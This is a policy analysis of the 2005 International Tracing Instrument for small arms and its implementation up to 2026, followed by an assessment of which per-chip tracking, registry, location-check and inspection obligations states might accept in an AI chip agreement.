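States agreed more easily on reporting. Under the Programme of Action they reported voluntarily, but the Instrument commits them to report every two years and to meet regularly to consider the reports. Developing countries also wanted a strong promise of aid, but the Instrument only commits states "in a position to do so" to "seriously consider" giving technical and financial help. Some delegations expressed regret about this in July 2005. Poorer countries therefore accepted new duties without any assurance of help in paying for them.

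### Cost and control

States generally accepted duties at the factory and in their own record-keeping more readily than duties at the border, on their own forces or towards an outside body. But there were several exceptions. States must keep import and export records for 20 years, even though these concern the border. New army weapons must meet the full factory standard, and the rule on illicit weapons creates work for the police. Governments must also answer other states and report to the UN. States also rejected some measures in the areas where they accepted duties more readily. They turned down all the proposed technical annexes, including two that offered voluntary guidance on marking and record-keeping.

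The US position also gives reason to doubt that states objected to border duties as such. In *Implementing of the International Tracing Instrument (ITI)* (2008), the US government described marking at both manufacture and import as critical to combating illicit trafficking. The United States had licensed importers who could mark the weapons, but a government that imports its own weapons and has no marking equipment would have to pay for the marking from its budget.

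The cost to governments and their control over information explain more of the outcome. Stamping imports and old army stocks is expensive, and states softened both rules. The rule on illicit weapons was easier to accept because it lets states destroy the weapons instead of marking them. Keeping a file for 20 years costs little once it exists. Control was at issue in the proposals for a central register and for requests from peacekeepers, which would have given outsiders access to records or a right to ask for them. The grounds for refusal let states control their answers to other governments, and states write their own reports.

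The working group departed from the precedent of the Firearms Protocol, weakening its compulsory import mark and doubling or tripling its ten-year minimum for keeping records. Some governments may have accepted the longer periods in return for concessions elsewhere, so a firm rule in the Instrument does not prove that every state wanted it.

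## Has the political form mattered since 2005?

Supporters of a political text predicted in 2005 that it would cover every state at once, work as well as a treaty and be easier to revise. Some governments that had wanted a treaty hoped states would strengthen the text later. The Instrument has applied to every UN member since December 2005, but fewer than half had reported for the latest round by June 2026. States have changed neither its wording nor its legal form. It is much harder to establish whether a treaty would have worked better.

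### Reports and traces

Small Arms Survey questioned 37 governments late in 2005. Thirty replied, and few of them had concrete plans for carrying out the Instrument.

The newest figures come from a UNODA official's briefing to states on 1 June 2026. States had submitted 83 national reports for 2024 and 2025, down from a record 120 in 2018, according to the machine-made transcript published by the United Nations (2026). The share of the UN's 193 members that reported fell from 62 to 43 per cent. The number may have risen since, because the reporting website stayed open after the 15 May deadline, according to UNODA (2026).

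| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| States that sent a report | 83 in 2026 | 120 in 2018 |
| States with tracing procedures | 69 | Not given |
| States that cooperate with INTERPOL | 54 | Not given |
| States that supplied data on traces | 22 | Not given |
| Reporting states that mark government weapons | 89% in 2026 | 81% in 2024 |
| Match rate in traces | 47% in 2025 | 42% in 2024 |

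Reporting fell in every region and was particularly low in Asia-Pacific and in Latin America and the Caribbean. All the states that abstained on the Instrument in December 2005 were Latin American or Caribbean, and several of them had complained that it was too weak. Low reporting doesn't prove that these states lost interest, since a small ministry may mark weapons carefully and still miss a reporting deadline.

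The percentages cover only the states that reported, and governments with good records are probably more likely to report. The rise in the marking of government weapons could therefore mean that more governments mark them, or that governments with poor records stopped reporting. UNODA attributes the rise to international aid, especially in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its comparison of individual states' answers is better evidence, because a change in which states report cannot affect it. In that comparison, only seven states changed their answer from "no" to "yes" on improving their marking practices between 2024 and 2026.

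Tracing seems to have grown quickly. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of requests that states reported sending rose by 400 per cent, and the number they reported receiving rose by 200 per cent. If every state reported, the two totals would grow at the same rate, because every request one government sends is received by another. The difference suggests that many requests come from or go to states that supply no data. Only 22 states supplied data, so a few active police forces could account for most of the increase.

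The match rate is presumably the share of traces that found a record of the weapon. UNODA called the rates uneven, and in some categories only 6 per cent of traces found a match. States answered 30 per cent of sanctions panels' requests in 2006 and 2007, but that figure can't be compared with the overall match rate of 47 per cent, because a state can answer a request without finding a record.

The UN also uses national reports to monitor progress on its development goals. Indicator 16.4.2 is the share of seized, found or surrendered arms whose illicit origin the authorities have traced or established. A worldwide percentage based on so few countries would be weak evidence about the others.

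UNODA's briefing gave no count of the states that name a contact point or mark imports. Evidence on contact points is mostly anecdotal. Small Arms Survey's *Precedent in the Making* reports that delegates at a 2011 UN meeting of experts said contact points with good lines of communication had often resolved even the most complex cases. But the United Nations' *Scattered, Fragmented Weapons-Tracing Data Hinders Effectiveness of Attack on Illicit Small Arms* (2010) reports that Australia told states that year that a number of arms-producing countries had not complied with its requests for information.

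Governments have given several reasons for slow progress. The United States blamed a lack of tracing laws and poor cooperation between governments. Guatemala said that tracing systems were a heavy financial burden on developing countries. Australia replied that its own reporting system had cost about 1,000 Australian dollars, but that sum almost certainly excludes the gun registers the system draws on. In 2026, states still mostly asked for help with marking, record-keeping and tracing, and Suriname said it was working to introduce legal provisions for marking firearms. A treaty might have helped ministers in such countries get a law passed, as its supporters argued in 2005. But it would not have paid for the marking machines unless donors had also accepted a firm duty to help, which they refused to do even in a political text.

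### Why the Firearms Protocol is a poor yardstick

The obvious comparison is the Firearms Protocol, which deals with much the same subject but is legally binding. It now has more than 120 parties. China, which in 2001 had opposed a commitment to negotiate a tracing treaty, joined at the end of 2023. The United States and Russia, two of the largest producers, are still not parties. The Instrument has covered all three countries from the start, so its supporters were right that it would quickly become universal, at least formally.

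The Protocol has stronger supervision than the Instrument. In 2020 its parties launched a system of peer review, which also covers the UN crime convention that the Protocol supplements. Two other parties examine each state's answers to a questionnaire. Under the Instrument, governments write their own reports, and no other state is assigned to check them. But the Protocol's legal force did not produce peer review by itself, since the Protocol had been in force for 15 years before the reviews began. States could also agree to review one another under a political text.

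Even with good data on both agreements, it would be hard to isolate the effect of legal form, because states choose whether to join the Protocol, and governments that find a duty easy are more likely to accept it in law. In an invented example, 80 of 100 parties (80 per cent) mark imported weapons, compared with 30 of 90 other states (33 per cent). If 70 of the parties were already marking imports before they joined, the treaty can have raised their rate by at most ten percentage points, much less than the gap between the two groups suggests.

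Some states outside the Protocol, including the United States, also trace many guns. By 2010, 2,800 law enforcement agencies around the world were using eTrace, the US government's electronic tracing system. A comparison of parties with non-parties would count the United States as a non-party, although its reasons for staying out have little to do with its ability to trace guns.

The two agreements also impose different duties, so their compliance rates would measure different things. A state that destroys its import records after 12 years meets the Protocol's ten-year minimum but not the Instrument's 20-year minimum. If it skips import marks because they cost too much, it breaks the Protocol, but under the Instrument it can still say that marking was not possible.

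Most parties to the Protocol are also committed to the Instrument, and many belong to regional agreements too. Brazil said in 2008 that the Mercosur countries already had binding rules on marking. If marking improves in such a country, its government may be responding to any of these agreements, or to a rise in gun crime.

A better test would take one duty that both agreements contain, such as marking weapons at manufacture, and compare how states carried it out before and after they ratified the Protocol. It would also compare them with similar states that didn't ratify. Researchers would need consistent reports over many years, but the number of reports is falling. The prediction that a political text would be as effective as a treaty therefore remains untested.

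### The vote of 2006 and the calls for a treaty

Under paragraph 38 of the Instrument, states are to review its implementation and future development at the conferences that review the Programme of Action. The first conference, held in 2006, only months after the Instrument took effect, ended without an agreed final document. Many delegations were unhappy with the general discussions at the biennial meetings of 2003 and 2005, but according to Small Arms Survey they could not agree on a new format.

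That October, the General Assembly's First Committee considered a draft resolution calling on all states to implement the Instrument, including by giving the UN the names of their contact points and explaining how they mark the country of manufacture or import. The draft also placed future meetings on the Instrument within the biennial meetings on the Programme of Action and set the next one for 2008 at the latest. The committee approved it by 172 votes to 1, with no abstentions (United Nations, *International Arms Trade Treaty Aim of Draft Resolution Approved by Disarmament Committee*, 2006). The United States cast the only vote against.

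The United States more likely objected to the cost of the additional meeting than to tracing. It had voted alone against the 2003 draft over its budget and had raised costs again in 2005. It probably did not object to tracing, since it had co-sponsored the Instrument a year earlier. This explanation is inferred from its earlier conduct, as its reason can't be determined from the vote alone. On the same afternoon, the United States also voted alone against a separate draft on preparing an arms trade treaty.

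The sponsors had kept the small arms draft modest by leaving out a European Union amendment on national controls over arms transfers and a Swiss one on the link between armed violence and development. The omissions disappointed the EU, which voted for the draft but did not co-sponsor it, and they did not win American support.

At the 2008 biennial meeting, the first since the Instrument's adoption, several groups of states asked for a treaty. Mercosur wanted the final document to support a legally binding instrument. The Caribbean Community said the Instrument should have been legally binding and should have covered ammunition. The EU would also have preferred a stronger and broader text, but gave the existing one its "unreserved support".

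The United Nations (2008) reported that the agreed draft contained wording that supporters and opponents of a treaty could each quote. One paragraph expressed the importance of adopting a legally binding instrument as a natural development of the Programme of Action. The draft also emphasised that negotiations had already decided the Instrument's character and that the critical task was to implement it. It did not require anyone to begin negotiating a treaty.

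States repeated the argument in 2010. Algeria urged them to include strong wording on a legally binding text in that year's final document. Jamaica, speaking for the Caribbean Community, said that the lack of legal force "grossly retarded" the Instrument's possible effectiveness. Morocco also called a binding instrument desirable but said that states should still work with the existing one. Chile and others wanted to extend marking to ammunition. States agreed on an annex about the Instrument, but no treaty talks followed.

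The demand for a treaty may have weakened since then. In June 2026 Guyana, speaking for the Caribbean Community, called for marking, record-keeping and tracing in full accordance with the Instrument, and for predictable aid. It did not ask for a treaty in the shortened statement it read out, though the full version may have done so. After 20 years, the Instrument has not become law, despite earlier hopes that it would.

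### Plastic frames and interchangeable parts

Changes in gun design have made some of the Instrument's marking rules harder to apply. In May 2011, government experts met in New York for a week to discuss marking, record-keeping and tracing. It was the first UN small arms meeting led by experts, and the organisers wanted practical discussion instead of prepared national statements.

Much of the discussion concerned handguns with polymer frames, which are lighter and cheaper than metal ones. Stamping metal usually leaves an imprint beneath the visible mark, but polymer is hard to mark durably. Manufacturers can fit a metal strip carrying the serial number, but criminals can remove the strip. Delegates noted that few military weapons had polymer frames, so the problem mainly affected the tracing of guns used in crime.

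Modular weapons cause a different problem. Their owners can routinely swap major components, so one weapon may end up with several serial numbers. If a rifle has 1207 on its frame and 3344 on a barrel taken from another rifle, a police officer who copies the number from the barrel will receive the history of the wrong weapon. The Instrument adds to this risk by encouraging marks on parts other than the frame or receiver.

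The experts also found practical obstacles to import marking. Stamping a finished weapon may damage it or invalidate the manufacturer's warranty. Laser engraving is safer for the weapon, but the mark is easier to remove. A factory may refuse to add the import mark during production, and it can't add one if a dealer sells the weapon abroad years later. Governments that skip import marks may therefore have technical reasons as well as financial ones.

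Traces also failed for reasons unrelated to new designs. Delegates named missing information in requests and the misidentification of weapons or marks as the leading causes of failure. Investigators often got the manufacturer or country wrong when a weapon was made under licence in a second country. Digital photographs of the marks can help prevent such mistakes, and states can use them without changing the Instrument.

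The main recommendation was to set up a technical committee of governments and industry to draft advice on marking new types of weapons. Small Arms Survey found little concrete follow-up by early 2012. States had put off deciding whether to hold more expert meetings until the 2012 review conference.

The review conferences of 2012 and 2018 adopted outcome documents but did not amend the Instrument. Experts met again in 2015. States did not agree to establish an open-ended technical expert group until the fourth review conference, in 2024. The UN General Assembly adopted the follow-up resolution without a vote that December.

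The group's mandate covers polymer and modular weapons and 3D-printed firearms, and it is to focus on international cooperation and aid. According to the United Nations' *Programme of Action on Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2026), the group meets for two or three days in 2026 and again in 2028, and must decide on its recommendations by consensus.

Printed guns are the hardest of these weapons to trace. A frame printed at home has no serial number from a licensed factory and no dealer's record of sale, so an investigator has nobody to ask. Informal gunsmiths had already created a similar problem. Benin said in 2008 that it had identified 350 weapons makers and needed help to train them in marking. A government can train the gunsmiths it has identified, but it is less likely to find everyone who owns a printer.

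### The biennial meeting of June 2026

The biennial meeting in New York from 1 to 5 June 2026 included the expert group's first session. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, opened the meeting by asking states to mandate digital traceability for all newly manufactured weapons, with tamper-resistant marks and real-time records, and to include ammunition "as appropriate". But UNODA said in a briefing that afternoon that 45 per cent of states were not ready even to consider new marking technologies.

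UNODA also presented a study of removed marks, which the 2024 review conference had requested. It drew on replies from 38 states, interviews with forensic laboratories and police, and data on more than 11,000 weapons from 28 countries. Ninety per cent of the states that replied had seized weapons with obliterated marks, usually removed with simple tools such as grinders and drills. The durability of marks is thus a common problem even for ordinary metal guns.

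The expert group met on 4 and 5 June under Michael Imran Kanu, Sierra Leone's ambassador. Kanu noted in his summary, in a second transcript from the United Nations (2026), that the Instrument does not formally define modular, polymer or 3D-printed weapons. Some states suggested that manufacturers be required to designate one primary component of each modular weapon. Only the number on that component would create an entry in the national database. If the frame were the primary component in the earlier example, police would search for 1207 and ignore the 3344 on the barrel.

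States disagreed about whether marks on secondary components were useful, and they reported different practices on how deep a mark must be for a laboratory to recover it. They also discussed stamping the serial number into the core component and using a laser for the other marks. Some states had made it a crime to download or possess design files for printed guns, and delegates discussed software that stops printers from making gun parts. Kanu issued the summary on his own responsibility, and it commits no government to any of these ideas.

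The American gun lobby opposed even this preparatory work. Shooting News Weekly's *‘We Have Lawyers’*, which sides with the National Rifle Association, warned that the study of removed marks would serve as evidence for stricter marking standards. It also complained that industry representatives had to stay silent during the expert sessions, although Kanu had met the association separately. Gun makers know most about production and would have to carry out any new marking rules, so excluding them from the discussion could lead to impractical advice. But they also have a commercial interest in avoiding new duties.

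On the last afternoon, the United States and Iran opposed parts of the meeting's outcome document. The United States objected to wording on aid, technology transfer and factors other than merit in hiring. It insisted that neither the Programme of Action nor the Instrument contained any commitment to transfer technology. Iran wanted the document to reaffirm that its measures were voluntary. It also opposed references to maritime trafficking, which it said would create expectations of new commitments that states had not agreed by consensus.

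Pax Christi International's *Report on the Ninth Biennial Meeting of States* (2026), written by a volunteer for the Catholic peace movement, describes the two states' concerns as not directly related to the small arms trade. That is fair for the American objections to language on gender, but aid and technology transfer affect whether poorer states can buy marking equipment and build databases. The objections also show that governments can be wary of a political text, much as they are of a treaty, because others may later cite a loose phrase as a promise.

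Between them, the United States and Iran asked for separate votes on five paragraphs. Belgium, South Africa, Ghana, Colombia and Nigeria wanted to keep the document whole, and the meeting rejected separate votes by 94 to 3, with 24 abstentions. Iran then requested a vote on the entire document, which passed by 128 to 1, with one abstention. The transcript does not name the state that voted against, but it was probably the United States, since Shooting News Weekly reports that the American delegation formally objected to the whole document. According to the same article, the chair used UN lawyers to prevent voting, but the article omits both recorded votes.

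The rules still required the 48-hour delay that had made a late vote on a treaty almost impossible in June 2005, but this time the chair proposed to waive it, and nobody objected. The United States and Iran had asked for votes themselves, so they had no reason to insist on the delay.

The majority could therefore adopt the outcome document over an objection, but that document does not change the Instrument. Changes to marking practice depend on the expert group, whose recommendations still need consensus. The group is due to report in 2028, or by the 2030 review conference at the latest, 17 to 19 years after experts first proposed a technical committee. None of this delay came from ratification, which supporters of a political text had wanted to avoid. They were right that a political text is legally easier to revise, but states must still agree on the revision, and that has taken longer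 than many treaties take to enter into force.

The United States continued its opposition in the autumn. On 29 October 2026, the First Committee approved the annual small arms resolution by 178 votes to 1, with no abstentions, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). The United States cast the only vote against, as it had in 2006. States had adopted the resolution without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025, though the number of co-sponsors had been falling, from 87 in 2022 to 76 in 2026.

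The outlet found no American explanation in the UN's record of the meeting. The United States voted against five other drafts on conventional weapons that day, including those on the Arms Trade Treaty and improvised bombs, so its vote probably reflects a wider policy rather than a complaint about tracing. The United States did not block a separate resolution on helping states curb and collect illicit small arms, which the committee adopted without a vote.

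## How far would states accept obligations on each individual AI chip?

If governments bargained over AI chips as they did over small arms in 2005, they would probably agree to a unique number on each chip and to records kept within each country. They would probably refuse a shared registry and outside access to their data centres. Location checks are harder to predict, because the Instrument contains nothing like them and some chip buyers are starting to accept them as a condition of sale. These predictions are inferred from one negotiation about a different product.

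### Proposals since 2023

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early and detailed scheme for checking how others use AI chips. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model it was training, and developers would keep enough information for inspectors to confirm how they had trained it. The scheme would fail if a developer could collect thousands of chips that inspectors didn't know about, so Shavit also wanted governments to monitor the chip supply chain.

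Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, developed the supply-chain idea into a proposal for an international chip registry. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and the factory would add a physical identifier to each chip. They thought evasion at the factory was unlikely, because few could build a plant capable of making untraced "ghost chips" near the state of the art. They left open how to add the identifier cheaply without damaging the chip, and how far the registry would intrude on privacy. As one answer, they suggested registering only certain chips, or only large volumes.

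A hypothetical treaty in Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) goes further. Governments would tell an international organisation the location and identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip. They would also keep data-centre-quality chips only in data centres and a few other kinds of site, such as factories and stores. Inspectors would aim to detect large numbers of missing chips, so they would not have to account for every one.

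That aim makes inspection much less work. Suppose a government declares 100,000 chips, but 1,000 of them have gone elsewhere. An inspector picks 300 numbers at random from the register and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 300 are present is about 0.99 to the power of 300, or 5 per cent, so the inspector has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Without unique numbers, the government could show the same chips at two sites. But sampling the register can't reveal chips that the government never declared, so the register has to start at the factory.

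Several proposals specify what these obligations could include. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would require owners to register their chips and their locations with a central regulator, and the entry would be updated when a chip is sold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also record each chip's declared purpose and have certified third parties routinely audit large facilities. It warns that a registry without credible checks could become merely symbolic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would begin with the United States and its allies, which would track each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction.

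The most demanding text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Each party would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find its large clusters of AI chips, move them to declared sites and submit a register. Inspectors would have access to the sites, transport hubs and records.

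MIRI's draft cites arms control precedents, including warship inventories under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the exchange of missile locations under START I in 1991. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the tracking of nuclear material and medicines. Small arms seem to have received little attention in this literature, although the tracing talks are a rare case in which nearly all states negotiated over giving each item a number and a record.

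### Washington, Nvidia and Beijing in late 2026

The United States is close to requiring location checks by law on the AI chips it exports. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises Senator Tom Cotton's Senate bill, which would give exporters 180 days to equip advanced chips with a means of verifying their location. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if someone diverted or tampered with a chip, or if it was not where the licence said.

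The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval the measures needed to join the package. Congress had not yet passed the Act.

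The Act leaves open how much it would require of each chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would allow facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips themselves. Company attestations resemble the national records that states accepted in 2005, but location signals require every chip to keep reporting after it is sold.

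A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 works at the level of shipments and customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting rules. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the US measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

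American policy on chip exports has changed often. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. In January 2026, new licensing reopened a route for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) counted this among the "mixed signals" about American aims. A foreign government might reasonably ask how long any American commitment on chips would last.

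Nvidia has moved towards the lawmakers' position. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's location software was optional when the company first described it. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive was due to face Congress, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It didn't say when the requirement would start. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records are used in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

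In public, the industry had been much more doubtful that tracking was feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the rules. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Still, Nvidia's decision to impose its own location checks makes it hard to argue that tracking is outright infeasible.

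Beijing has treated location features as a security threat. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and referred to American calls for location tracking. Parameter, an investment news site, also reports that Beijing cautioned Nvidia after American lawmakers pressed for mandatory tracking. Nvidia answered that its software has no "kill switch" to disable a chip remotely, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025). That may reassure commercial buyers, but it does not address a government's objection to American officials knowing where its chips are.

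### From the factory number to foreign access

In 2005, states readily accepted duties that were easy to meet and left information under their own control. They softened more burdensome duties and refused to give outsiders access. The table applies this pattern to a chip agreement open to all UN members. Confidence is highest for obligations that closely resemble ones states made decisions about in 2005.

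| Duty for each chip | Closest decision in 2005 | Likely outcome for chips | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique number from the factory | Accepted | Accepted | High |
| Records kept by makers and governments | Accepted, for at least 20 or 30 years | Accepted, with each state choosing its method | Fairly high |
| Reports of resale to the owner's government | National records accepted, import marks softened | Accepted, with qualifiers | Medium |
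| Answers to another state's questions | Accepted, with grounds for refusal | Accepted, with wider grounds for refusal | Medium |
| Location checks | None | Resisted, except as a condition of sale | Low |
| Foreign inspection of declared stocks | None, though states agreed to report on themselves | Refused | Medium |
| International registry open to outsiders | Refused | Refused | Fairly high |

Adding a unique number to an AI chip costs almost nothing compared with the chip's price, and the few companies that make the chips could do it without any work by importing countries. Choosing what kind of identifier to require is harder. A thief can grind off an engraved code or copy it onto another chip, whereas a secret cryptographic key inside the chip is harder to copy. To check the key, a server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with the key, and the server compares the signature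 with the one it expects from that chip. In 2005, states left the marking method to each government, and they would probably do the same for AI chips.

Record-keeping should also be easier for chips than for rifles, because a few companies would hold the manufacturing records. A chip becomes obsolete long before an assault rifle does, so states could require records to be kept for shorter periods than 20 or 30 years.

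Tracing is likely to fail when chips are resold. Suppose a company in state A sells a chip to a cloud provider in B, which resells it to a broker in C, and the chip then reaches D illegally. If only the manufacturer keeps a record, the trace ends at B, just as it did for the stolen rifle without an import mark. A duty to report resales would close the gap, but importing countries would have to do most of the work, and they resisted a compulsory import mark in 2005 largely because of the cost. Entering a sale in a database is cheaper than stamping a pistol, so they should object less on those grounds. Governments might still insist on the qualifier "to the extent possible", especially for small sales and second-hand chips.

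A duty to answer questions about a chip resembles the tracing duty of 2005, but states may agree less often on which chips are illicit than on which weapons are. The Instrument lets the requesting state decide whether a weapon is illicit, and most governments agree that a rifle stolen from an army depot is illicit. An AI chip in China may be illicit only because American law forbade the export. A government whose own law allowed the resale would probably not promise to identify the buyer at Washington's request. States might therefore limit the duty to chips that are illicit under both countries' laws, which would exclude many of the cases that matter most to the United States.

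Location checks work by timing a reply. A server sends the chip a signal, and the chip signs and returns it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 3 milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Using several servers can narrow the area where the chip could be.

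The Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but perhaps not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait. The method also depends on keeping the chip's key secret, because smugglers who extracted it could use a computer in Malaysia to respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is unclear whether current chips are secure enough to prevent this.

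The 2005 talks give only indirect evidence about location checks. States then refused a register that would have disclosed their weapons before anything went wrong, and a location check likewise reports on chips that nobody has stolen. But buyers are already agreeing to these checks. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, who said that the company would adopt the software if this helped its customers get approval. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners. However, these are companies that want chips, and their governments have not promised to accept the checks.

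In the tracing talks, states never came close to agreeing on foreign inspection, and they would not even give UN peacekeepers the right to send a tracing request. States are more likely to accept inspection as a condition of buying chips. According to Tom's Hardware, an American draft framework of March 2026 included possible on-site inspections for orders of 200,000 or more of Nvidia's GB300-class chips. A government that wants that many chips may let inspectors into one new data centre, but letting them into every site with AI chips, including those of its army and intelligence services, would be a much larger concession.

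The last duty in the table, an international registry, is the closest to something states considered and rejected in 2005. States might be more willing to accept a chip registry that held only totals for each country, because a total reveals less than a list of owners and addresses. But that would no longer be an obligation on each individual chip, and nobody could use the registry to trace one.

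### Where chips differ from rifles

Obligations on manufacturers are easier to impose for AI chips than for small arms because the chip industry is more concentrated. Many countries make small arms, and informal gunsmiths and people with 3D printers make some too. Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip, so a small number of governments could arrange for almost every new chip to carry an identifying number. This concentration also reduces the need for a universal agreement. Nvidia can set conditions for cloud companies around the world, whereas in 2005 no single arms producer could have made registration a condition of selling rifles to the world's armies.

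The high price of each chip also makes states more likely to accept such obligations. If, for illustration, marking and recording each item cost $10, this would add 2 per cent to the price of a $500 rifle but only 0.03 per cent to the price of a $30,000 chip. States might therefore accept a rule like the one on import marks for chips without weakening it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that AI chips are easy to carry and that factories make millions of them a year. But at $10 each, marking and recording even five million chips would cost $50 million, which is less than the price of 2,000 of them.

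The United States, the leading producer, has partly reversed its position. In 2005, it supported marking small arms but would not accept a treaty. Congress is now preparing to require location checks on chips, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tag on every exported chip. The United States is therefore more likely to accept numbering and resale reports for chips than it was to accept a tracing treaty.

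The United States might not accept the same duties for itself. The Chip Security Act concerns exports and would not cover chips in American data centres. Under an international agreement, the United States would presumably have to report those too, and its companies and armed forces own many chips. Washington can also pressure other countries, which gives it less reason to accept obligations in return. The November rule includes a warning that the Commerce Department may consider import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

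States would be much less willing to accept obligations on each chip if these involved sharing location data. A foreign government learns nothing from a rifle's serial number until somebody finds the rifle, but a current list of AI chips and their locations would show how much computing power a country has, where it is concentrated and how quickly it is growing. An enemy could use the list to choose targets. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That may be true of what a single ping reveals about a chip's work, but the combined results would still be sensitive, and more accurate checks would reveal more of what governments want to keep secret.

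Unlike a rifle, a chip can also be used remotely. A company in Shanghai can rent one that stays in Malaysia. The chip's number, resale record and location check would all be correct, but would not identify the user. Until November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centres from renting out computing power in this way, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An agreement to control who uses AI chips would therefore need records of customers as well as hardware. Cloud companies guard customer records closely, so states would find the full set of duties harder to accept than duties on the chips alone.

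Finally, governments disagree about the purpose of controls on chips. Almost all of them want to keep rifles away from criminals, even if some also supply rebels. They do not similarly agree on keeping AI chips from China, and China will not help to build a system that does so. An agreement to limit dangerous AI everywhere might find wider support, because each side would gain from knowing about the other's chips.

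### A treaty that numbered missiles

Governments have accepted legally binding duties on individual items that were far more sensitive than AI chips. Under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, every intercontinental ballistic missile, submarine-launched ballistic missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier. Each side gave the other lists of these weapons and their bases twice a year, and notified the other when a weapon moved or changed status. Inspectors could visit up to 18 times a year and compare the identifiers on the weapons with the lists. The US Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

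The treaty therefore combined several duties that states refused or never considered in the tracing talks. It required states to record numbers and locations, allow inspections and give a foreign government access to the data. This is strong evidence that states will sometimes accept such duties on goods they consider vital to their security.

Several conditions made it easier. Only two governments had to agree. Their duties were reciprocal and their arsenals were similar in size, so each side learned about as much as it revealed. Each could deploy no more than 700 of these missiles and bombers, far fewer than the more than 100,000 chips that Nvidia's software already covers. The two governments also had decades of practice under earlier treaties, and good reason to fear a nuclear arms race in which neither knew what the other had.

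An agreement between the United States and China on AI chips would also have only two parties, and its duties could be reciprocal. Reciprocity would be harder than for missiles, because the United States probably has many more advanced chips and would reveal more in absolute terms, while China might fear putting its weakness on record. The number of chips is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because the sample size depends mainly on what share of missing chips the parties are prepared to overlook, as the example of the 300 sampled chips shows. To detect a loss of 1 per cent, inspectors would need to check about 300 chips whether the register contained 100,000 or ten million, though they might overlook the loss of many more chips in the larger stock.

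New START broke down even though it was legally binding. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. A chip treaty would face the same risk that one side stops sharing data when relations worsen. It would also need frequent revision, because chips change much faster than missiles.

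### Three legal forms for a chip deal

A politically binding text open to all states could cover both the countries that make chips and those that smugglers move them through. Judging by the International Tracing Instrument of 2005, it could include a serial number applied at the factory, national records, contact points and a qualified duty to answer tracing requests. Governments should agree from the start that the text will be political, as they did for ammunition in 2021, so that states don't weaken its content for fear that it will become a treaty.

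The need for consensus would weaken a UN text, because China could block anything that looked like American tracking and the United States could block anything that applied to American data centres. The text would also leave out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a UN member. Taiwan or its companies could make a parallel promise, but China would probably object to any wording that treated Taiwan as a state.

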